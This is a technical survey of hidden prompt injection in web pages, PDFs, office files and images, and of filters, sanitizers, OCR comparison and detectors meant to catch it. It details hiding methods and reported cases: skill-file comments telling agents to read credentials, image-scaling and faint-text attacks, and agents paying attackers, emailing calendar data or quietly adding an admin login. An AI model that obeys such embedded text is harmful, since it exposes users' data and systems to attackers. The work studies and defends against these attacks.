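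Rules against tiny or faint text need thresholds. The researchers counted text as hidden if its font size was one pixel or less (1,358 injections), and an element as hidden if its width or height was one pixel or less (851). Full transparency was rare (20). The most common method was a text colour close to the background colour (2,397). A rule to catch this needs a minimum contrast and the colour behind the text, which may come from a different element or a photograph. The researchers used a contrast ratio of 4.5, which accessibility guidelines recommend for normal text. That was reasonable for studying text already identified as an injection, but a filter that applied it to whole pages would delete pale grey captions that most visitors can read.

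Off-screen text is hard to define. Only 20 injections used large offsets to push text off the page, while 1,802 were outside the visible part of the window. The lower half of any long article is also outside the window until someone scrolls, so a rule must check whether scrolling would reveal the text. Another 1,860 injections were behind other elements, a case none of these rules covers.

All of the rules also rely on the page being finished when they run. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it. The attackers used many methods on one page, so a filter that stopped most of them could still let one through. They encoded some instructions in a script that decoded them after a delay and added them to the document tree. A check of the raw HTML would find only the encoded string, and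 a check of the tree before the delay ended would find nothing. The attackers split other instructions across several elements, so a filter that examined each element separately would find only fragments.

The fix is to run the check in a browser after the page's scripts have run, and to extract the agent's text from the same document tree. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* verified visibility by opening each page in an automated browser, waiting 30 seconds, and inspecting the suspicious text's computed style, its position, and any elements covering it. By then, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in HTML elements were gone. Many pages had probably changed since the original crawl, but some sites may serve different content to automated browsers. A filter that downloads its own copy of a page may also receive different content than the agent does, so it should check the copy the agent will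 read.

### Two tests of hidden instructions

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, compared summaries of 282 web pages, half clean and half with an added instruction. They hid each instruction in one of eight places, chosen at random. They gave two models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B, both the full HTML and the visible text, and checked by hand whether each summary followed the instruction. In one case, text in the page's description tag made the model summarise customer reviews in the voice of a pirate.

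Llama followed 41 of the 140 hidden instructions, and Gemma followed 22. Llama followed 17 in description tags, 12 in comments, 10 in transparent text and 2 in hidden scripts. Gemma followed instructions in the same places, except for the scripts. Neither model followed an instruction in an undisplayed block, an ARIA label, alt text or an encoded attribute. The researchers did not test a filter, but giving the models only the visible text would have removed most of the instructions they followed. Transparent text could have remained, because the innerText property includes it.

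Alt text is not safe in general. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, found that models often followed instructions placed in it. They built a collection of 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts and tested systems that search the collection and pass the best matches to a model to answer a question. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models followed instructions in the retrieved pages even though the prompt told them not to.

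| Placement | No defence | HTML sanitizing | Unicode normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen text | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Alt text | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| ARIA labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |

HTML sanitizing (here, removing hidden elements and risky attributes) cut the first three rates by 60 to 67 per cent. It barely changed the rate for ARIA labels, probably because the sanitizer, DOMPurify, keeps those labels by default. About half the pages were visible variants, which sanitizing is supposed to leave alone, so not all the remaining successes were failures of the rule. The last column shows the results when the model also had to cite a passage for every sentence, which helped in every row.

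Guo and Wei also tried revised attacks on 2,350 real pages. With sanitizing alone, the success rate rose from 12.0 to 15.8 per cent, and with all defences it rose from 4.3 to 5.4 per cent. Of the attacks that got past the defences, 49 per cent were commands in the visible body text, which hidden-content rules are not meant to catch.

### Comments in Markdown skill files

Software did the checking in the cases so far, but people often check skill files by reading them. A skill is a set of instructions, usually in Markdown, that tells an agent which tools to use for a task and how. Markdown allows HTML comments, which don't appear when a website or code editor displays the formatted version. The agent, however, generally receives the source text, including the comments.

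Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, added such a comment to a legitimate code-formatting skill, with instructions to list environment variables (settings that often contain passwords), read credential files and send data to an outside address. The user asked only for code formatting. Both models tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, named at least one of the sensitive tools in their output, but neither did so with the clean skill. No tools ran in the experiment, and naming one counted as a success, so the result is stronger evidence that the comment reached and influenced the models than that a deployed agent would leak a password.

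When the researchers added a prompt telling the models to treat skills as untrusted, along with restrictions on what the agent could execute, both models stopped proposing the tools and reported the hidden text. The test covered only one task and two models, so it is weak evidence that a warning in the prompt is reliable. The researchers also recommend showing reviewers the text that the model will receive, or stripping hidden content first. Either would give the reviewer and the model the same text. Stripping requires a Markdown parser, because a simple search-and-delete would also remove comments that belong to code examples, damaging any skill that teaches HTML.

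### What HTML sanitizers got wrong

Web developers have for years removed the dangerous parts of HTML, mainly to prevent cross-site scripting (XSS). In an XSS attack, someone posts a comment that contains a script, and the script runs in other visitors' browsers. A sanitizer deletes scripts and other risky markup before the site displays the comment.

Braun, in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, traces many sanitizer failures to parsing the same HTML twice. A library such as DOMPurify parses a comment into a tree, deletes forbidden elements, and writes the tree back out as text. The site inserts this text into the page, and the browser parses it again. The second tree can differ from the first, partly because HTML parsing depends on the surrounding elements. For example, a browser drops the tags of a table row that appears outside a table. Markup that was harmless when the sanitizer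 checked it can therefore become a running script in the visitor's browser, which is called mutation XSS.

The fix is a sanitizer built into the browser. Developers call its main method, setHTML(), on the element that will hold the new content. The method parses the HTML once in that element's context, removes forbidden parts from the resulting tree, and inserts that same tree into the page. Braun and the other designers first planned a function that returned cleaned text, but they could not have prevented developers from inserting that text in the wrong place. Alfy (2026) points out that a built-in sanitizer also stays consistent with the browser's parser, while the maintainers of a separate library have to keep up with every browser release.

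Most major browsers now support the Sanitizer API, which includes setHTML(). Firefox 148 was the first to ship the standardised version, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*. Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API* dates that release to February 24, 2026, and lists the API as part of the HTML Standard. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists support in Chrome and Edge from version 146 and none in Safari.

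Many AI systems fetch and clean pages on a server, where no browser is running. Hong, a software developer, notes that JavaScript programs on servers still depend on libraries with their own HTML parsers, which may parse a page differently than browsers do. A developer can avoid this by running an automated browser on the server, but that takes more time and memory.

The API solves only the parsing problem. It removes markup that could run as code, but it does not remove English sentences addressed to a model. If the settings strip styles but keep text, sanitizing can even make a hidden instruction harder to spot, because it removes the evidence that the instruction was hidden. A hidden-content rule therefore has to run before any step that removes styles.

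### Hidden instructions on the live web

Three investigations in 2026 looked for prompt injections on real websites. In April, Google reported on searches of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had the Gemini model judge the matches, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection. The genuine cases were mainly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, mostly with crude instructions. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the initial number could be very low.

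*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports confirmed injections on 9,676 pages across 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, or about 8 in a million. This is a minimum, because the researchers searched for known English phrases and could not check text in images or pages behind a login. Site owners wrote most of the injections, often to protect their content or expose bots. About 87 per cent of all the injections in the study, including some from two other sources, were invisible to visitors.

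Unit 42 found a different mix in its security data. The largest group, 37.8 per cent, was visible text, often in a part of the page that people skip, such as the footer. Another 19.8 per cent were in HTML attributes, and 16.9 per cent used styles that stop an element from displaying. The two samples are not comparable, because header injections make up half of the first one and Unit 42 does not list headers as a delivery method. But if an agent's traffic resembles Unit 42's data, even a perfect hidden-content rule would miss more than a third of the injections.

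Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such a page had fooled a working ad-review system, but live attack pages have sometimes worked in tests. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a fake documentation site, found by the security company Zscaler, with instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The instructions were off-screen or in structured data. Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 models, and 4 of them made the payment.

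### Menus, labels and collapsed text

A rule that deletes everything hidden would stop many of these attacks, but web designers also hide text for ordinary reasons. Menu entries stay hidden until someone opens the menu, as do the answers on many help pages until someone expands them. An agent that has to cancel a subscription may need a link inside a closed menu. Labels for screen readers are often off-screen or one pixel wide, and attackers hide text in the same ways. If a rule deletes an icon button's label, an agent that reads the page as text may be unable to tell "delete" from "download". Deleting structured data can remove the most machine-readable version of prices and dates.

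Guo and Wei found that sanitizing and Unicode normalisation together reduced the share of questions their system could answer by about 2 percentage points and slightly lowered search quality. But their system only answered questions from posts and never had to operate a menu or a form, so a browsing agent's performance could drop much more.

An agent with a live browser can avoid some of this loss. The filter can withhold closed sections but keep the buttons that open them, then check the new text when the agent opens one. It can also keep short labels on buttons and links, with a length limit that leaves little room for an instruction. For an agent that downloads a page once and cannot click, the filter could instead keep the hidden text but mark it as hidden. The lower compliance with browser snapshots gives some support for marking, although those snapshots preserved the page's structure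 and did not contain explicit warnings. Neither approach stops an attacker from putting an instruction where the agent has good reason to look, such as under a collapsed heading about refunds.

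## Visibility rules for PDFs and office documents

A filter running inside a live browser can check the same document tree that the browser uses to draw the page. A PDF instead contains one set of data for drawing its pages and another for recovering their text, and a program can use either without the other.

### Two paths through one file

A page in a PDF is a list of drawing commands. A command that places text specifies a font, a position and a series of character codes. Each code points to a glyph, a shape stored in the font, and the viewer draws that shape at that position. The viewer can do this without any information about which letter the shape represents.

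Search, copying and screen readers need letters, so an extractor separately converts the codes used to draw the page into characters. It first looks for a table in the font that assigns a Unicode character to each code. If there is no table, it tries to infer the characters from the glyph names, and if that fails too, it treats the codes as characters. Extractors differ in how they make these guesses. A PDF can also attach replacement text to a passage, mainly for accessibility and copying, which some extractors return and others ignore.

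The PDF standard, ISO 32000, does not require the text a PDF displays to match the text that software extracts from it. A font can draw an R for a code that its table lists as an A, and the file will still open normally. According to *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, this results from the design and is not a defect, since fonts with unusual encodings need a separate table to be searchable. The standard also predates the practice of giving PDFs to language models. A mismatch used to cause a failed search or a garbled paste, but now it can change what a model tells someone about a contract.

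### Four families of mismatch

The same study describes 25 mismatches, which fall into four families.

Three involve overridden text, where the page is fully visible but a font table or replacement text gives the extractor different words. A reader might see "SAFE" where the extractor returns "FRAUD".

Eleven involve hidden text, which the extractor returns but the viewer doesn't show. The text may be white, transparent, tiny, off the page, covered by something else, or in a switched-off layer.

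A PDF can store its text in any order, not just reading order, because each piece of text has its own position on the page. If a file stores a two-column price list one column at a time, some extractors return all the products followed by all the prices, and the model has to infer which price belongs to which product.

The remaining eight involve font decoding, where the font lacks some of the information needed to recover its letters. Viewers still draw the page correctly, but extractors guess the letters in different ways and may return scrambled text, or Chinese characters in place of English letters.

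A visibility rule is a hidden-content rule for documents, so it can help only with the hidden-text family. In the other three families, which account for 14 of the 25 mismatches, the extractor gets the wording, order or spelling of visible text wrong, and the file has no hidden passage for the rule to remove.

### Exposure in parsers and commercial services

The researchers started with a machine-readable description of the PDF format and had a language model propose places where programs might handle the format differently. They turned the proposals into 532 groups of test files and ran them through several PDF engines. The engines gave different results on 154 groups, including 72 where the extracted text differed. The researchers then merged cases with the same cause and kept only the stable ones, which left the 25 cases.

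They then tested 16 programs and pipelines that process PDFs, and every mismatch produced wrong text in at least one. Of the ten programs that can both draw pages and extract text, Adobe Acrobat had the fewest exposures, with 9, although it failed to export any text in several other cases. PDFium, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, had the most, with 22.

The researchers then tested seven commercial services, using the models offered in March 2026. The prompts were ordinary requests to summarise an article or answer a question about a document. The number of mismatches that put false content into the answers ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. A mismatch counted as successful if it worked in at least one of ten calls, but 161 of the 169 successful combinations of mismatch, task and service worked in at least eight. When the researchers removed the mismatches from the files,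 none of the 1,260 runs produced a false answer.

These documents contained false claims and wrong answers rather than instructions, so training a model to refuse injected instructions would not have helped.

The software that prepares a document for the model seems to matter more than the model itself. Three Claude models of very different capability were vulnerable to the same 15 mismatches. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's own interface but 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two popular desktop programs that run models on the user's own computer passed on false text for 16 and 17 of the mismatches. A company that has tested one service or program with its documents would need to test again after switching to another, even if the model stays the same.

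### Rules that look for hidden text

OpenDataLoader, an open-source extractor, was the only one in the study to advertise a built-in filter against prompt injection. In the configuration tested, the filter removed text of near-zero size, text squashed to zero height, and text in switched-off layers. It let through the other eight kinds of hidden text, including white and transparent text, as well as one font-table override and two reading-order mismatches. Its rules targeted particular hiding methods, so it could not catch any that its developers had not covered.

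The service for Kimi K2.6 appeared to remove hidden paragraphs but not hidden characters attached to a visible word. When the researchers asked for a review code printed on the page, the model returned the code with extra characters at the end. A filter that assumes hidden text comes in whole blocks would fail this way.

Rules can test how text looks when drawn instead of how it was hidden. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies such rules to 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Its detector flags text that is smaller than about 4 points or very close to the background colour. It also draws each piece of text and flags it if the pixels barely vary or if ink covers less than 1.5 per cent of the area. These last two rules can catch text that is invisible for a reason nobody anticipated. A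 language model then checks whether each flagged passage is a deliberate attempt to influence the screening. Only about 2 per cent of résumés reach this step, so checking a résumé takes just 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a cent on average.

The researchers compared this with a second detector, which gives a vision-language model the page images and the extracted text and asks which text is missing from the images. This detector took 24.8 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per résumé. On the 62,029 résumés that both detectors could process, the rules had an estimated precision of 86.1 per cent and the vision model 92.7 per cent. The rules raised false alarms over decorative text in the background colour, watermark fragments, and unusual headers. The vision model sometimes reported that plainly visible text was hidden.

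Recall is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged, and found no hidden text. A sample that small is compatible with hidden text in up to about 3 per cent of them, or some 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as the detectors correctly flagged.

Across the full collection, the rules and language model flagged about 1 per cent of résumés. More than 90 per cent of these hid material such as lists of skills or invented experience, and contained no instruction. Once converted to plain text, a hidden skills list looks like any other, so a phrase filter has nothing to match. Two general-purpose injection detectors that used only the text found 7 and 5 per cent of a sample of confirmed cases.

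### PhantomLint's comparison of text and image

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, avoids listing hiding methods altogether by comparing the text that a program extracts with the text that OCR can read on the drawn page. The tool works as follows:

1. It divides the document into blocks of text and searches each block for passages similar in meaning to ten stock phrases, such as "recommend accepting this paper".
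2. If a block contains a suspicious passage, the tool finds the smallest region of the page that the block occupies.
3. It draws that region as an image and runs OCR on it.
4. It lists the words that are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR text.
5. If the missing words overlap with the suspicious passage, it reports a hidden prompt.

The region must be small because a paper about prompt injection may contain the same instruction twice, visible in one paragraph and hidden in another. If the tool compared whole pages, it would find the words in the visible paragraph and miss the hidden copy. The procedure also avoids the false alarms that keyword rules raise on text about attacks. The first step flags a quoted instruction, but OCR can read it, so the tool raises no alarm.

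OCR can also detect text that people can't see. The software Murray used could read almost-white letters on a white background, so the tool blurs low-contrast regions before reading them.

The evaluation covered 3,402 documents. PhantomLint found the hidden prompts in all 26 files that Murray built to test different hiding methods and in all 113 real documents that contained them. It did not flag the 6 documents with visible prompts. The other 3,257 documents were papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. The tool wrongly flagged three of these because of OCR errors, a false-positive rate of about 0.092 per cent.

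That is a very low rate on a large and realistic collection. The perfect recall is less impressive, because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the tool's list. A hidden instruction worded differently might never reach the OCR step, and a hidden list of skills probably wouldn't. PhantomLint also found no hidden prompts in the ICML papers, although the conference's organisers had reported some in accepted papers. The authors may have removed them from the final versions, or the tool may have missed them.

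The comparison also checks only for extracted words that are missing from the image, regardless of their order, so it would miss a visible sentence that the extractor had dropped or a table whose cells came out in the wrong order. Checking for both would be possible, but OCR makes its own mistakes with columns and tables, which would probably cause many more false alarms. Still, comparing the two views has an advantage over using either alone. As *CrackedPDFs* points out, a detector that reads only embedded text can miss attacks in the pixels, and one that relies only on OCR can miss hidden objects in the file.

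### The cost of drawing every page

PhantomLint took 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, a simpler combination of rendering and OCR took over 20 seconds per academic paper, while a static scanner, which inspects a file's structure without rendering it, took under 0.3 seconds. At those rates, 10,000 papers would take less than an hour with the static scanner and more than two days with rendering and OCR.

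The scanner looks for features that can make the two views differ, such as replacement text, text that is never painted, and fonts without a character table. It flagged all 25 test files, as expected, because the researchers had written a rule for each. It also flagged five of seven samples from an unrelated attack toolkit. Of the two it missed, one used metadata and the other used zero-width characters, neither of which it was designed to find. The table shows how often it flagged ordinary documents.

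| Family | 5,000 PDFs from the web | 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The last figure is high because LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use, often produces fonts without a character table. The researchers inspected 30 of the font-decoding findings, and all were harmless. A filter that blocked every flagged file would reject many ordinary scientific papers.

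The scanner is more useful for deciding which files to render. At most about 10 per cent of the academic papers would need the slow check, so the average time would be around 2.3 seconds (0.3 + 0.1 × 20) instead of more than 20. However, if the scanner has no rule for a mismatch, the file would skip the slow check as well.

A service could also skip text extraction and give the model images of the pages. Gemini's web chat seemed to do this with short documents. None of the 25 mismatches worked on it in one-page files, though 12 worked through Gemini's API. The researchers then added harmless pages before the page with the mismatch. Still none worked at 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages. The service had apparently switched to extracted text, perhaps because each page required more image processing, and it did not notify the user. Someone who tested only short files would have concluded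 that the service was fully protected.

### Invisible text with a legitimate purpose

Some invisible text helps readers. Software that makes a scanned document searchable typically places invisible text over the image of each page, using the same "do not paint" setting as some hidden injections. A rule that deletes all unpainted text would leave a text-only model with an empty document. Comparing the text with the image works much better, because the two match apart from occasional OCR errors. This comparison works less well for descriptions of pictures, which blind readers rely on and which have no visible counterpart. A filter could keep those but label them as descriptions, so that the model does not mistake them for part of the page.

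Academic papers contain hidden text of both kinds. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a July 2025 audit that found 18 preprints with the kind of hidden reviewer instructions that Collu and colleagues tested. Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026) reports that the journal Nature also counted 18, by authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. Hidden instructions have since appeared in court cases too. Lrytas reports that a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais in May 2026 over instructions to an AI system in white text on a white background, and Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, describes a filing with a similar aim.

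But hidden text can also expose reviewers who use AI against the rules. One preprint that Murray found included an instruction for any AI reviewer to use the phrase "methodically considered", so that its authors could recognise an AI-written review. The organisers of ICML 2026 used this method on every submission. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an invisible instruction to use both in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both phrases by coincidence.

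The organisers detected 795 AI-assisted reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models, and checked each case by hand. They rejected 497 papers, which Agarwal and colleagues link to 398 of those reviewers. The true number of violations was probably higher, since the method was easy to defeat and public for most of the review period. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. These results are good evidence that hidden PDF text could still influence leading models in early 2026, at least when the request was harmless.

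A visibility rule can't distinguish conference organisers' instructions from an author's demand for a good review, because both are invisible text addressed to a model. A conference can avoid this problem by scanning submissions as they arrive and adding its own hidden instructions afterwards. However, if a reviewer's software strips hidden text, it will remove those instructions too.

Removing hidden text would not stop authors from influencing AI reviewers. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that visible edits within normal academic practice, such as rewriting the abstract or expanding the list of contributions, can sway these reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an attack that revised a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's feedback without changing its evidence. The attack succeeded 75.1 per cent of the time and raised scores by an average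 of 1.21 points on a 10-point scale.

### A sixth question on an algebra quiz

Hidden text can also change a task without containing an obviously suspicious instruction. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. Both had five questions and an optional challenge, but the second also had a sixth question, a simple quadratic equation, that existed only in the PDF's text layer. Howard asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, to produce a complete answer sheet for each version.

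Both assistants answered only the visible questions in the first version. In the second, both also solved the sixth question, although they had noticed something odd. Claude wrote that the question was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it included the answer for completeness. Codex stated that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, but then solved the problem anyway.

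The hidden layer contained other requests, including one for the model's name and version, one involving a cryptographic signature, and a phrase from *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly complied with any of these. The sixth question was different because it looked like part of the work Howard had asked for.

There was only one run per assistant and version, so the experiment can't show how often this happens. But it does illustrate a gap in PhantomLint's method. The tool would probably have skipped the sixth question, because an algebra problem does not resemble any of its ten phrases. Comparing all of the text with the drawn page would have revealed the question, but would have required running OCR on every block.

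### Word files and slides

A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a compressed archive of separate parts, with the main text in one and headers, comments, notes and styles in others. The developers of a text extractor have to choose which parts it reads and how it interprets them. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies 21 ways in which these choices can give a model facts that Microsoft Office does not display. In tests of four commercial interfaces, the models repeated the planted fact in 48 to 76 per cent of trials. All nine extraction tools that the researchers tried on Word files extracted text marked with Word's "hidden" setting.

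Extractors also leave out content that people can see. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten extractors and found 19 kinds of hidden content that at least one of them read, and 12 kinds of visible content that at least one dropped. In one of Li's examples, the footer of a manual gives the maximum safe pressure for a machine. An extractor that reads only the document's body drops this limit, so every sentence in a summary can be accurate even though the warning is missing. A visibility rule can't restore the missing text because it only deletes text.

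Researchers disagree on what counts as visible in an office file. Li treats speaker notes as hidden because a slide show does not display them, while Liu and colleagues exclude them from their list because PowerPoint has a dedicated area for them. The choice greatly affects a filter because 71 per cent of presentations in Li's sample of real files had speaker notes, whereas 7 per cent of Word documents had hidden text. Deleting all notes would remove much of the explanation from many lecture slides.

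Slides also have a reading-order problem, since each text box has its own position and the format does not specify a sequence. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors that Li tested returned the boxes of a simple slide in the wrong order. On another slide, misordering could turn a statement that a contractor indemnifies a client into the reverse. Li tried five attacks, including this one, on eight chat assistants and coding agents, and at least one worked on each system.

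Li's proposed defence, Prism, uses the file's markup to determine what text Office would display, and passes only that text to the model. This takes about half a millisecond per document because most visibility and number-format settings are explicit in the file. When the markup is not enough to determine what Office would display, Prism renders the document in several programs and compares the results.

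## Text reading and filtering for images and screenshots

Developers usually check photographs, scans and screenshots by running OCR first and applying their existing text rules to the result. A typical pipeline has four steps:

1. The system shrinks the image to a size that the model accepts.
2. OCR software recovers any text in the image.
3. A filter checks the recovered text against its patterns and word lists.
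4. If the filter finds nothing, the system passes the image to the model.

Here the filter receives the OCR text, F(x), while the model receives the image itself, M(x). The pipeline therefore relies on three assumptions: that OCR extracts any text the model reads, that both process the image at the same resolution, and that any harmful content in the image is text.

According to *Multimodal prompt injection*, OpenAI introduced an OCR-based detector in response to FigStep, an attack that turned a forbidden request into a picture of text. Models had learned to refuse such requests as text but not as images. The detector extracted the words from the image and ran the normal content filters on them. A later version of FigStep split the request across several smaller images, so that no single image contained all of it. A filter could join the fragments before checking them, but it would have to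 join them in the order the model reads them.

### Images that change when they shrink

Reducing an image from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 leaves one pixel for every 16. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block of 16 and drops the rest, so a person looking at the original mostly sees pixels that the model never receives. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some much more weight than others. In both cases, a small share of the original pixels can determine most of the image the model receives.

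Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show a readable instruction once a system has shrunk them. The security company's attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and on the AI agent Genspark. In one demonstration, a user uploaded an image to Gemini's command-line tool, which then emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker without asking, because the default settings of the connector used in the test approved every tool call automatically.

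In that demonstration, the user was the only check, but an OCR filter that runs on the full-size upload would probably miss the instruction too. Running OCR after the image is shrunk fixes this, unless the model's provider shrinks it again.

A filter can't reliably predict how an image will look after a later resize. Software libraries implement the same scaling method in slightly different ways, and Trail of Bits had to use test patterns to identify each product's method before attacking that product. A filter that makes its own small copy with a different library may be checking a different picture from the one the model receives.

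### Faint and slanted text

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers, who work for the rival browser company Brave, hid instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background. Comet recovered the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The researchers suspected that Comet used OCR but couldn't confirm it because the browser isn't open source.

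If the system did use OCR, the OCR recovered text that a person could not read, and the failure came after that step. The instruction got past the rules for cleaning a page's text because those rules don't apply to screenshots. A filter on the recovered text could at least have checked the instruction.

In July 2026, the AI security company DeepKeep disclosed cases in which OCR recovered less text than the model did. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes two methods. One used white text on a white background, and the other slanted or distorted the text until OCR-based scanners could no longer read it. In one test, a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website, using a public repository that contained such an image. The model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker, without mentioning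 it.

DeepKeep tested two OpenAI and two Anthropic models. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reports that all four followed the hidden instructions with both methods, although they would have refused the same commands written as ordinary text. Davison adds that success rates varied between the models. The demonstrations are good evidence that the attack can work on widely used models, but little evidence of how often it would work in practice.

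Antipov attributes the gap to the way OCR matches characters to expected shapes, whereas a vision-language model (one that accepts both images and text) interprets the image more broadly and can handle poor contrast, noise and odd angles. The size of the gap depends on the OCR software, since the program Murray used on PDFs could read almost-white text.

### Instructions without words

Better OCR would not help a keyword filter catch a command conveyed only through pictures, because there are no words to extract. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes puzzles in which a row of ordinary drawings stands for a programming command. One puzzle led a model to write a program that prints a greeting, and another led a model to delete a file.

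Older systems often turned an image into text before the language model read it. Newer models such as Meta's Llama 4 cut the image into patches, convert each patch into a list of numbers, and process these lists and the user's words as one sequence. A drawing can therefore affect the model much as a word does, without becoming text that a filter could intercept. According to NVIDIA, training models to solve visual puzzles makes attacks that use images this way more practical.

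### Repairs to the pipeline

The resolution problem is the easiest to fix. The system can shrink the image once and give the same copy to the filter and the model. Trail of Bits prefers limiting the size of uploads to shrinking images at all. If a system has to transform an image, the company recommends showing the user the version the model will receive, even in command-line tools. It advises against simply looking for the safest scaling method, because attacks aren't limited to the methods it tested.

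A preview would have exposed the instruction in the calendar attack, but not DeepKeep's white text, which is invisible at any size. A preview also doesn't help when an agent fetches images from a repository with nobody watching.

A filter can also compare the OCR text from a screenshot of a web page with the text in the browser's document tree, much as PhantomLint does to find hidden text in PDFs. Besides hidden text, this comparison can find words that appear in the OCR output but not in the tree. Those words must come from an image, where an attacker might put an instruction but a shop might also put a product label or logo, so the filter could apply its patterns to them instead of blocking every mismatch. It can still miss faint text inside an image file, because both the OCR output and the tree may lack it.

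None of these repairs deals with picture puzzles. NVIDIA recommends checking the model's proposed actions and asking for confirmation before sensitive ones. Trail of Bits considers a similar measure the strongest defence against its own attack. It recommends never letting text in an image trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit agreement.

### Image detectors on web attacks

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well existing detectors find attacks on web agents. Its image half has 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images, mostly screenshots. The malicious images come from six published attacks. Four add something visible to a page, such as a pop-up, a forum post or a form field. The other two, VWA-Adv and WebInject, change pixels so slightly that a person doesn't notice.

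The researchers tested five detectors. The table shows the percentage of images flagged by the two with the highest overall recall: GPT-4o, prompted to judge whether an image is malicious, and a version of the smaller model LLaVA trained on examples of attacks. It also shows the percentage flagged by at least one of the five.

| Images | Number | GPT-4o | Trained LLaVA | Any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
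| WASP (forum posts and issue reports) | 84 | 92.9 | 57.1 | 100.0 |
| VPI (pop-ups, emails and messages) | 145 | 93.8 | 11.0 | 95.2 |
| EIA (added form fields) | 496 | 77.6 | 30.2 | 84.1 |
| Pop-up | 216 | 75.5 | 57.9 | 84.7 |
| VWA-Adv, product images | 298 | 3.0 | 9.4 | 28.9 |
| VWA-Adv, screenshots | 283 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| WebInject | 500 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 12.8 |
| Harmless images | 948 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 13.8 |

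GPT-4o flagged 81 per cent of the images with visible attacks, but only 9 of the 1,081 with imperceptible changes. Its overall recall of 38 per cent therefore depends mainly on the proportion of each kind in the benchmark. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better, at least on the visible attacks.

The imperceptible changes contain no letters or shapes for a detector to recognise. An attacker calculates them to change the output of a particular model. In VWA-Adv, the target is a captioning model that describes images for the agent, and the altered image makes it write a caption that serves the attacker. In WebInject, the target is the agent's own model, and the attacker needs access to its internal parameters. A different model used as a detector may respond to the altered image as it would to the original.

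JailGuard, another of the five, flagged only 13 per cent of the altered product images and 5 per cent of the WebInject screenshots. It makes several slightly modified copies of an image, uses a model to describe each one, and flags the image if the descriptions differ too much. This should in principle work against these attacks, because small modifications ought to disrupt the attackers' finely tuned changes and make the descriptions vary. JailGuard may have missed most of the images because it used MiniGPT-4 for the descriptions, while the attackers had tuned the images for other models.

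A text check can help with VWA-Adv if it reads the caption, since that is what the agent receives. The text half of the benchmark has 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless passages, including 298 captions of altered product images. Only 94 of these captions contain an explicit instruction. PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to judge a text, flagged 40 per cent of the 94 and none of the other 204.

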